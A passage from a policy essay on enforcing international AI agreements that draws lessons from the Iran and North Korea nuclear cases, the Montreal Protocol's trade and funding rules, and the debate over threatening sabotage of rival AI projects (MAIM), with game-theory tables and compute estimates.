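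The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, concluded that the strikes had destroyed or disabled every installed centrifuge at Iran's three known enrichment sites, according to Iran International. But the highly enriched uranium may well have survived. In October 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency believed most of it was still at the bombed sites, the Arms Control Association reported.

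Nobody outside Iran could confirm this, because the strikes ended inspections. Before the strikes, inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The agency withdrew its staff for their safety by the end of June, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. A deal in Cairo that September set out how inspections would resume. By February 2026 inspectors had been to every undamaged nuclear facility except a power plant under construction, according to PBS, but Iran had not let them into any that were bombed. The agency had to rely on commercial satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its 60% uranium. The images showed regular traffic at the entrance but not what the vehicles were carrying.

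Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, shortly before their right to use it expired. UN sanctions returned on 28 September, although Russia and China dispute that this was valid. In November the IAEA's board demanded a full account of the uranium. The same day, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, announced in a letter to Grossi that Iran was ending the Cairo agreement (FDD 2025). Iran's ambassador to the agency blamed the military attacks for the whole situation (Najafi 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). But Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol four years before the attacks, and had never properly explained the traces of uranium that inspectors found at undeclared sites.

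### The war of 2026 and the stalemate that followed

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after American-Iranian talks in Geneva. Their air campaign, which lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, damaged the entrance to the Natanz plant and wrecked a factory that made heavy water for reactors. But the IAEA's reports in June had changed very little since late February, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. The agency still could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was.

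Iran applied its own pressure by attacking shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. The United States responded in April by blockading Iranian ports, which hurt Iran. Fortune (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that President Masoud Pezeshkian had threatened to resign unless Iran's leaders approved a ceasefire deal, and that the central bank expected essential food and medicine to run out by late August.

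On 17 June, Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum, reproduced in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026). Iran again promised not to develop nuclear weapons and agreed to at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, by a method still to be settled. A final deal would decide whether Iran could keep enriching uranium. The United States promised to end all sanctions as part of that deal and to help arrange at least $300 billion for reconstruction. The memorandum offered Iran more than the 2015 deal had, in exchange for much vaguer commitments.

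The United States and Iran remained far apart, according to *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026). Trump suggested he would accept a 15-year halt to enrichment, but Iran wanted a shorter one. He still seemed to want the diluted uranium sent abroad, and Iran wanted to keep it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that fighting over the strait resumed in July and that the United States reimposed its blockade. The 60 days allowed for a final deal ran out in August.

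On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. According to the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the board should have done this under its own rules after finding the violation in June 2025, but it put it off at five meetings to give Iran more time. Of the board's 35 members, 23 voted in favour, and China, Russia and Niger voted against. New UN sanctions are still unlikely because Russia and China could veto them, as The Philadelphia Inquirer pointed out.

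By late 2026 the IAEA knew less about Iran's enrichment than at any time in over 20 years. Its only inspections of the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). It did not know the exact location of the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant the next day, when the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

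Iran was still a party to the NPT, although its parliament was debating whether to leave (Euronews 2026, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*). On 5 December Araghchi, the foreign minister, said talks were possible if Washington was serious. The American blockade was still in place, and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy said only five or six ships a day were using the strait, down from more than 3,600 a month (about 120 a day) before the war (Xinhua 2026, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*).

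### North Korea: a violator that left

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It told them it had separated plutonium only once, in a small amount. Plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so chemists can work out when someone last purified it. The inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times.

The agency asked to see two sites where it suspected North Korea had hidden nuclear waste. North Korea refused. In March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the treaty, but suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994, but millions of people in Seoul lived within range of North Korean artillery. The United States instead negotiated a deal under which North Korea froze its plutonium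 production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

That freeze lasted eight years, monitored by IAEA inspectors. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, and oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that its withdrawal from the nuclear treaty would take effect the next day, claiming that it had served the rest of its notice period ten years earlier. The other parties to the treaty have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. They made no serious attempt to force North Korea back, and it tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

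The Security Council imposed sanctions after that test and tightened them repeatedly. By the end of 2017 they covered most of North Korea's exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and China was enforcing them fairly strictly. Recorded exports fell by about 86% in 2018. Kim Jong Un met Trump three times in 2018 and 2019 and stopped testing long-range missiles for a while, but he kept his weapons. North Korea has also found other income by stealing billions of dollars in cryptocurrency and selling Russia shells and missiles for the war in Ukraine. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

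The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more. No IAEA inspector has been in the country since 2009.

A danger for any treaty is that using force against one party can persuade others to hide more or leave earlier. Iran stayed in the nuclear treaty and was bombed twice, while North Korea left and was not bombed, so an Iranian official might conclude that Iran should have left and built a bomb. But North Korea could threaten Seoul long before it had nuclear weapons, and it had China as a neighbour and ally. If Iran had announced its withdrawal, Israel might have attacked sooner.

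### Three explanations of what happened with Iran

Supporters of sanctions argue that they led Iran to negotiate. In 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil and international payment networks cut off Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half, and in 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president after he promised to seek sanctions relief. The interim nuclear deal followed that November. But the United States had also made an important concession by accepting that Iran could keep some enrichment. Sanctions probably made Iran willing to negotiate and helped to determine the terms, but they did not make it give up enrichment. The blockade of 2026 similarly led Iran to sign a memorandum that left the main nuclear questions unresolved. A blockade is also an act of war, so its result is weak evidence of what sanctions alone can do.

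Others conclude that sanctions failed. Iran went from about 160 centrifuges in 2006 to 19,000 in 2013, while the UN was imposing sanctions. Its stock of enriched uranium was about 80 times larger in June 2025 than when the United States left the nuclear deal, despite even harsher American sanctions. These figures are strong evidence that sanctions did not stop the programme, although it might have grown faster without them.

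A third view is that the American withdrawal destroyed a working bargain. The timing supports this, because Iran kept to the limits until well after the United States left, and Bloomberg (2026) describes the same order of events. The best reply is that the deal only postponed the problem. The limit on centrifuges would have begun to ease in 2026 and the limits on enrichment would have ended in 2031, so Iran might have expanded its programme later without breaking the deal.

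Sanctions worked between 2012 and 2015, when they were combined with a realistic offer. The sanctions after 2018 came from the United States, which had just abandoned its own offer, so Iran could no longer expect compliance to bring lasting relief.

### How often sanctions achieve their aims

The best-known study of sanctions, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), covers 204 episodes since the First World War. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far it achieved its aim and from 1 to 4 on how much sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. By that standard, 34% of the episodes succeeded. The rate was 51% when the aim was a modest change of policy and 21% when it was to stop a military adventure.

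Political scientist Robert Pape thought this far too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. The dispute is partly about what counts as a success, since Pape excluded trade disputes and required that sanctions alone explain the concession.

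Both counts may miss the cases in which sanctions work best, because when a government abandons a plan for fear of sanctions, nobody imposes any. Nicholas Miller found evidence of this deterrent effect in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). Since the United States made sanctions on nuclear programmes a standing policy in the 1970s, the states that have started such programmes have mostly been those with little to lose by angering the United States. Earlier in that decade, American pressure had helped to stop the programmes of South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on the United States for their defence.

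Sanctions over AI would probably follow the same pattern. A credible threat of sanctions could deter a country that depends on American chips and markets from starting a forbidden project, and that success would rarely appear in the statistics. Iran and North Korea have already lost most of their trade with the United States, so they have much less to lose from new sanctions.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

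Inspectors can confirm that Iran's 441 kg of uranium is gone by watching Iran dilute it, because uranium cannot be copied and making more takes thousands of centrifuges. A trained AI model is a file, and one with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive that someone could carry in a pocket. Inspectors could watch a government delete the file without knowing whether another copy existed, and bombing the data centre would not help if there were a copy elsewhere.

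Uranium also leaves traces. Western officials suspect that the particles inspectors found at undeclared Iranian sites come from a weapons programme that ended in 2003. These traces are the main reason a 24-day wait for access was tolerable in 2015, since even a thorough clean-up rarely removes every particle. In 24 days, the hypothetical project with 1,000 H100s would finish more than four-fifths of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run, and its owners could then remove the chips.

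AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, so a country can have nuclear electricity without weapons-grade material. Many countries import their fuel and have no enrichment plants, so they lose little by giving up enrichment. Civilian and harmful uses of AI are harder to separate, because the same training run can produce a model that helps chemists design medicines and helps hackers break into a bank. Every party would give up something under a strict limit, so more of them would be tempted to stay out or cheat. But supervised access to advanced chips would be a more attractive reward for joining than help with nuclear power.

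AI development could also move too fast for the nuclear procedures. The IAEA's board took 15 months to report Iran to the Security Council after finding a violation. In that time, 1,000 H100s could complete 15 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a row. An AI agreement would need penalties that begin automatically unless the parties vote to stop them, as the snapback did. But the United States and China would both have to give up their veto over these penalties, even when they were the target. In 2015, the permanent members of the Security Council accepted such a rule only for sanctions against Iran.

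The comparison works best for hardware, because inspectors could track AI chips much as they tracked Iran's centrifuge parts. But inspectors in Iran could no longer monitor centrifuge production after February 2021, more than four years before the first strikes on Iran, and they have never been able to work out how many centrifuges it built after that.

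## The ozone treaty: trade rules that brought outside states in

Russia, Iran and North Korea are parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. By 2009 every UN member had joined. The treaty pressured outside states through trade and paid poorer countries to comply. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to concentrate advanced AI research in one international body, cites the treaty as a precedent.

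### What the treaty threatened and offered

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. The main threat to it came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foams. The Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, but the parties later replaced this with a complete phase-out by 1996.

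An unusual voting rule let the ozone treaty's parties act quickly. As DeSombre (2000) explains in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, two-thirds of the parties can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, if they include majorities of both developed and developing countries. Six months after formal notice, the change binds every party, even those that voted against it. An AI agreement with such a rule could lower its training limits as algorithms improved, but the United States and China would have to accept that other countries could outvote them.

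The trade rules are in UNEP's *Article 4*, published by the UN's environment programme. The 1987 version set out several steps:

- From 1990, parties could not import CFCs from outside states.
- By 1992 they were to list products containing CFCs, and then stop importing those from outside states too.
- By 1994 they were to decide whether they could also ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents.
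- They had to discourage exports of CFC technology to outside states and stop subsidising them.

An outside state could escape the import bans if the parties found that it was obeying the treaty's limits anyway.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person a year could delay their cuts for ten years. In 1990 the parties agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay for poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on its committee. The fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007 (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*).

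### How membership grew

The dates below come from UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009). The totals count the European Community as a party.

| Date | Parties | Notable members by then |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1988 | 30 | United States, Soviet Union, Japan |
| End of 1990 | 65 | Brazil, Iran |
| End of 1993 | 130 | China, India, South Korea |
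| End of 1995 | 150 | North Korea |
| End of 1999 | 171 | Kazakhstan |
| September 2009 | 196 | Iraq, Timor-Leste |

Timor-Leste was the last state to join, which made the protocol the first environmental treaty with universal membership, according to UNEP's *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification* (2009).

Researchers disagree about whether trade or money did more to bring countries in. DeSombre argues that the trade ban worked on countries that had to import CFCs, but not on China and India, which could make their own and might have formed a rival trading bloc. In her view, the fund won them over. The dates support her. China joined the protocol and accepted the amendment that created the fund on the same day in June 1991, and India did the same a year later. But Brazil, whose joining she also credits to the fund, had joined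 in March 1990, before the London meeting adopted that amendment. South Korea fits the trade explanation better. It exported cars and electronics, and it joined more than nine months before accepting the amendment.

### Why staying out became more expensive than joining

Barrett, an economist, argues that a treaty without a world government to enforce it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no country can gain by leaving it or by failing to carry out its own threats. Environmental treaties usually fail this test because a country that stays out still benefits from everyone else's pollution cuts, and may even attract the factories that the cuts drive away.

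The treaty threatened to ban trade with countries that stayed outside it, so a CFC producer in one of those countries stood to lose more customers each time another country joined. The threat was credible because carrying it out would benefit the parties by keeping production from moving abroad. Barrett says that the threat was enough and that the parties never had to impose the restrictions. The parties also dropped a proposed ban on goods made with CFCs after experts found that it was not feasible.

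*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) uses a game to show how the pressure to join builds. Five countries each decide whether to join a treaty. A country that stays out saves 5. Each country that joins produces a benefit of 2 for all five. Trade with each partner is worth 3, but members and outsiders do not trade with each other.

If k other countries have joined, joining is worth 2(k + 1) + 3k, and staying out is worth 5 + 2k + 3(4 − k).

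| Other countries that have joined | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 22 | 13 |

The tipping point comes when three of the five countries have joined, because each remaining country then does better by joining too. Each country's payoff is 22 if all five join and 17 if none do, but no country wants to join first. Without the trade rule, a country would always get 3 more by staying out than by joining.

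Barrett and Dannenberg had students play this game for money. In one version, a single vote imposed the trade penalties on the whole group, but players could still refuse to contribute. Of the 19 groups that tried this, 15 cooperated successfully. In another version, the penalties began only if at least three of the five players voted for them, and those who did then had to contribute. Almost all of the 19 groups that tried this version succeeded. When the researchers cut the value of trade to 1 per partner, a player gained by joining only if all four others joined, and fewer than half of the groups succeeded under the single-vote rule.

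The Montreal Protocol had a similar safeguard. It could enter into force only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. An AI agreement could likewise wait until the United States, China and the main chipmaking countries had all ratified it, so that none of them would bear the costs alone.

### Cheating by parties

Universal membership did not end cheating. DeSombre reports that in the 1990s CFCs were second only to narcotics by value among goods smuggled through some American ports. Much of the supply probably came from Russia, which had joined early but received extra time to stop production.

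A more serious breach followed the 2010 worldwide ban on CFC production. Scientists expected the atmospheric level of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, to fall faster. By 2013 it was falling more slowly, according to the *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) from NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the two monitoring networks. The scientists announced in 2018 that somebody was probably making the gas again.

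Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan helped to locate the source, as Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) describe in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*. They recorded high levels of CFC-11 when polluted air arrived from the mainland. Researchers used wind data to trace that air and found that emissions had risen mainly in the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from eastern China rose from about 7,000 tonnes a year before 2013 to 15,000 in 2014–2017. Levels of two related chemicals changed in the same way, which suggested new production and not just leaks from old foam.

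Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reports that the Chinese government cracked down after the findings. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes. This decline accounted for roughly 60% of the worldwide fall, give or take 30 percentage points. The scientists could not locate the remaining emissions because the monitoring network has gaps.

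Other countries could detect the breach without China's permission because the gas drifted across the border, whereas an AI training run leaves no such chemical trace. The case also ended easily because Beijing had far less reason to protect illegal foam factories than it would have to protect a secret military AI project.

### The same tools applied to AI

The ozone treaty's main measures have fairly close counterparts in research on AI agreements. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists coordinated export controls among the possible subjects of an agreement and asks how countries could share AI's benefits.

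| Ozone treaty | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| No CFC imports from outside states | No AI services from outside states |
| No imports of products containing CFCs | No imports of cars, phones or software that contain outside states' models |
| Possible ban on goods made with CFCs | Ban on goods that outside companies designed with forbidden AI |
| No support for CFC factories abroad | No sales of AI chips, chipmaking machines or computing time |
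| Extra time and a fund for poorer countries | Supervised computing and help with its cost |

The MIRI draft already includes offers of supervised computing and a ban on chip sales. MIRI has also proposed refusing AI services from outside states. Like the CFC ban, this would be a credible threat because members' own companies would benefit. A ban on goods designed with forbidden AI would be even harder to enforce than the one the ozone parties dropped, because nobody can tell from examining a medicine or an engine which model helped design it.

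Refusing to sell chips is different because it costs the sellers money. They lose little as long as customers in member countries want every chip they can make. But if an agreement stopped large training runs, those customers might need fewer chips, and the manufacturers would look for buyers outside the member countries. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea would then have to keep blocking those sales.

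Payments to join can also backfire. In 1996 China applied to the Multilateral Fund for money to convert one factory making halons, ozone-destroying gases used in fire extinguishers, while it was building other halon factories. The fund's committee then restricted such payments. In a separate decision, it ruled out paying to convert or close any plant built after August 1995. An AI fund would need a similar cut-off date, or governments might build data centres to be paid to close them. It would also need much more money. At 2025 prices, everything the ozone fund had received by July 2007 would buy about 73,000 H100 AI chips, or 730 for each of a hundred countries.

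### What Russia and Iran still have to lose

Russia and Iran already face heavy Western sanctions and cannot legally buy the best American chips. Neither sells much AI abroad, so refusing to import their AI services would hardly hurt them. They still have their trade with China to lose.

Barrett and Dannenberg's game can illustrate how much depends on China. Suppose four of the countries are the United States, the EU, Japan and China, and the fifth is Russia. Of those four, only China now trades with Russia.

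| Situation | Russia joins | Russia stays out |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, EU and Japan have joined, but China has not | 8 | 14 |
| All four have joined, and Western sanctions on Russia continue regardless | 13 | 13 |
| All four have joined, and sanctions end if Russia joins | 22 | 13 |

If China stayed out of the treaty, joining would be a bad choice for Russia because it would lose its only trading partner. If China joined, Russia would lose that partner by staying out, but this would only make the two choices equally attractive. Russia would have a clear reason to join only if the West also lifted its sanctions.

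The game exaggerates China's leverage by assuming that members would cut off all trade with outsiders. A treaty modelled on the ozone rules would restrict only AI goods, and Russia could manage without more AI chips. To put real pressure on Moscow, Beijing would have to threaten to stop selling the machine tools and electronics Russia uses for its war, or to stop buying Russian oil. Carrying out that threat would hurt Chinese companies and weaken China's partner against the United States, so Moscow might not believe it. Barrett warns that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe.

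Iran is in a similar position. China bought most of Iran's oil before the American blockade of 2026, so it would have considerable leverage if that trade resumed. Iran would gain far more from an end to the blockade and sanctions than from access to chips. But the United States wants concessions on uranium in return for sanctions relief, as it wants concessions on Ukraine from Russia, and it cannot easily offer the same relief again for an AI agreement.

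Trade may also become a weaker incentive. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign an AI agreement and press others to follow, but he is unsure whether countries with and without advanced AI will still gain much from trading with each other. A government that expected AI to do most of its country's work might care less about losing foreign markets.

### Substitutes and military advantage

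Companies could replace CFCs fairly cheaply. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists reasonable substitutes and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries among the reasons for the treaty's success. DeSombre notes that the substitutes were not ready when negotiations began. The chemical company DuPont had stopped looking for them around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when regulation seemed likely. Many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs at first, but CFC manufacturers were well placed to sell them and so had a reason to support the treaty.

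AI companies could similarly sell narrower systems, such as those for designing medicines or forecasting the weather, and regulation might encourage them to develop more of these. But a government that wants AI able to do any kind of work, including research into better weapons, would not regard a weather model as a substitute.

A government might expect a decisive military advantage from advanced AI, which no army gained from keeping CFCs. In the game, joining is worth only 9 more to Russia than staying out, even with China in the treaty and an offer to lift sanctions. Russia would refuse if it valued the military advantage of staying out at more than 9.

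The ozone treaty could also work before reluctant states joined. It took 22 years to reach universal membership, and Iraq joined only in 2008. A small country that kept using CFCs in the meantime did little damage, whereas a single state that had not yet joined could cause an AI agreement to fail. Trade pressure would also work more slowly for AI, because chips last for years, while a country that loses its supply of CFCs soon has trouble refilling its refrigerators.

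## Sabotage and attack as the last step of enforcement

If an outside state keeps training a forbidden AI model despite export controls and sanctions, other governments can either accept the result or try to stop the project by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for threatening force. It describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that seeks to dominate others through AI must expect them to disable its project before it succeeds.

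The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. But under MAIM, states threaten to attack a project that has not yet hurt anyone, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

### The argument for threatening sabotage

The argument runs as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could overpower all the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.
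2. Other states would see the project coming, because it needs enormous data centres and AI companies guard their secrets badly.
3. They could disable it, by cyberattack or, if that failed, with missiles.
4. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt.

States would escalate in steps, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. The target could back down at any step. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make the standoff safer by explaining in advance which projects would provoke them and by building data centres far from cities.

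### How dangerous is a rival's lead?

One state's AI threatens the others only if it is much better than theirs. Wildeford and Delaney pointed out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model to keep up. A state that fell further behind might still have nuclear weapons. According to an article in Lawfare, if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world.

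*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AI systems could do AI research without people. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr answers that superintelligence will probably emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Mazarr works at RAND, an American research organisation that has published several critiques of MAIM. The faster fall in OpenAI's prediction error since early 2026 is some evidence against a slow transition. It does not show that one country will pull far ahead, because its rivals may speed up too.

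This premise holds less well for the states most likely to stay outside an agreement. A Russian project with 1,000 H100s, for instance, would at first pose little threat to the United States or China.

### Would other states recognise the project?

Foreign analysts can count large data centres, but they also need to know what people inside are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, notes that DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials because much of the progress came from better methods, which satellites cannot detect. Arnold also describes the opposite mistake, in which American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, take this for a bid for superintelligence and order an attack.

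False alarms could easily outnumber real projects. Suppose 20 of 1,000 suspicious sites hold a forbidden project, and an intelligence service flags 90% of those but also 10% of the innocent sites. It would flag 18 real projects and 98 innocent sites. If other states attacked every flagged site, about five out of six attacks would hit an innocent site.

Critics also object that MAIM has no clear red line. A state could automate a little more of its AI research each month without ever taking a step that obviously justified an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully automated AI research. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that a vague line can still deter. For example, the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, and nobody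 has tested that limit.

That example is only partly comparable, because an attack on a power grid is recognisably hostile, while companies train models every day. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the proposal is partly circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. MIRI proposes setting the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers, as its draft treaty later did. Compliance with such a limit is easier to monitor at a site with 100,000 chips than at one with 1,000.

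### Could they disable it, and would the threat deter?

Data centres are easy to hit. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes them as large, fixed sites that depend on local power, water and data connections. X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026) reports that Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that a third commercial data centre, in Bahrain, was also hit.

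Stopping a whole national effort is much harder. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined state to disperse its computing, bury it or rebuild it elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be buried easily, and that protecting them would take time and money that the state could otherwise spend on research. Both sides may be right about different projects, since a gigawatt campus is nearly impossible to bury but 1,000 chips would fit in an ordinary bunker with 1.6 megawatts of power.

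If sites became well protected against hackers, the standoff might get more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that states would then have only missiles to threaten with, and no milder step to try first.

A copy of the model kept elsewhere would also survive an attack. Developers regularly save copies during training so that they can resume after a fault, and a thief could hold one too. In a defence of MAIM posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, stealing a model counts as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. That makes sense if the aim is a balance of power, but each theft makes the problem worse if the aim is for nobody to have the model.

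MIRI concludes that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. In the war games its analyst David Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued them more slowly.

The prospect of delay may not be enough to deter a government from starting a project. Suppose success would be worth 100 times what the project costs. Trying is worthwhile as long as the chance of success is above 1%, so sabotage alone would have to work more than 99% of the time to deter it. Otherwise the attackers must threaten some further punishment, and that can lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and Washington might guess this and ignore Chinese threats.

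Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threats would be useful even if they did not stop a project, because they would slow it and push the state towards less alarming methods. They think the dangers their critics describe come from the race itself. They argue that without agreed steps, frightened governments would attack anyway, and with less warning.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later tried to put numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader:

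- a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless;
- a 60% chance that, if so, Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months;
- a 60% chance that the United States would then back down.

Multiplied together, these probabilities give about 25%. They are one analyst's judgements, but the argument is demanding even with higher estimates. If each step had an 80% chance, the chance of all of them holding would be only 51%. A six-month delay is also far shorter than what most people who want a halt are asking for.

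### The debate in 2026

Several 2026 publications proposed ways to make attacks less tempting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could lower the risk of preventive war by convincing rivals that it would not use advanced AI to dominate them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient instead of trying to win the race or restrict it. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to hide, disperse and harden their own.

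Dispersing chips to protect them from foreign missiles would conflict with the draft treaty's rule that large clusters stay in declared sites, and would make the chips harder for foreign inspectors to check.

Others want governments to prepare for attacks. In September Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, urged the United States to start planning strikes on Chinese data centres in case China was about to reach AGI (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He called this the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war, according to a French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) called for the United States to commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if anyone attacked American AI infrastructure. If the United States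 adopted both proposals, it would threaten China with the same kind of attack that it had promised to punish.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) doubts that states would fight a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and may be unable to eliminate a rival's programme anyway. Leaders' scepticism makes war less likely, but it also weakens any agreement that depends on their willingness to strike.

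### What earlier attacks achieved

States have attacked suspected nuclear weapons programmes several times. Three cases before the bombing of Iran in 2025 are the most useful for comparison.

| Target | Immediate result | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed it before it started running | Began a secret weapons programme |
| Suspected reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israeli aircraft destroyed it near completion | Cleared the site; is not known to have rebuilt |
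| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, discovered in 2010 | The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about 1,000 centrifuges | Replaced them and expanded |

Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor long served as the model of a successful preventive strike. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to show that its effects were mixed. Losing the reactor forced Iraq to take a slower technical route, but the strike also turned a vague interest in nuclear weapons into a secret programme to build them. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

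Israel's raid on Syria is the best case for force. Syria had one large reactor, apparently built with North Korean help, and could not easily get another. Israel said nothing in public about the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. But Syria never admitted to a weapons programme, so nobody can be sure how determined it was to build a bomb, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war.

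Researchers widely attribute the Stuxnet worm to the United States and Israel. MIRI estimates that it affected about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the attacks, and that the worm may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses. But the worm killed no one, and Iran did not respond with missiles.

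*Attacking the Atom* (2011), a wider study by Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann, covered attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007 and found that they only sometimes delayed a programme. The research does not settle whether attacks usually strengthen a government's determination, because there are few cases and nobody knows what each state would have done without an attack. It does give good reason to expect an attack to delay a programme rather than end it, particularly when the target keeps its scientists and learns to hide its work.

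For AI the delay might be short, because algorithms improve while the state recovers. If an attack leaves a share s of the state's chips, and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor g each year, the remaining chips can do the original job in the original time after

log(1/s) ÷ log(g) years.

The table's figures apply if the state gets no new chips. The middle column uses the recent rate of improvement, and the last column uses the slower rate that one forecast gives if a treaty restricts research.

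| Share of chips destroyed | Delay at 3-fold a year | Delay at 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 11%, as with Stuxnet | 6 weeks | 3 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 1.7 years |
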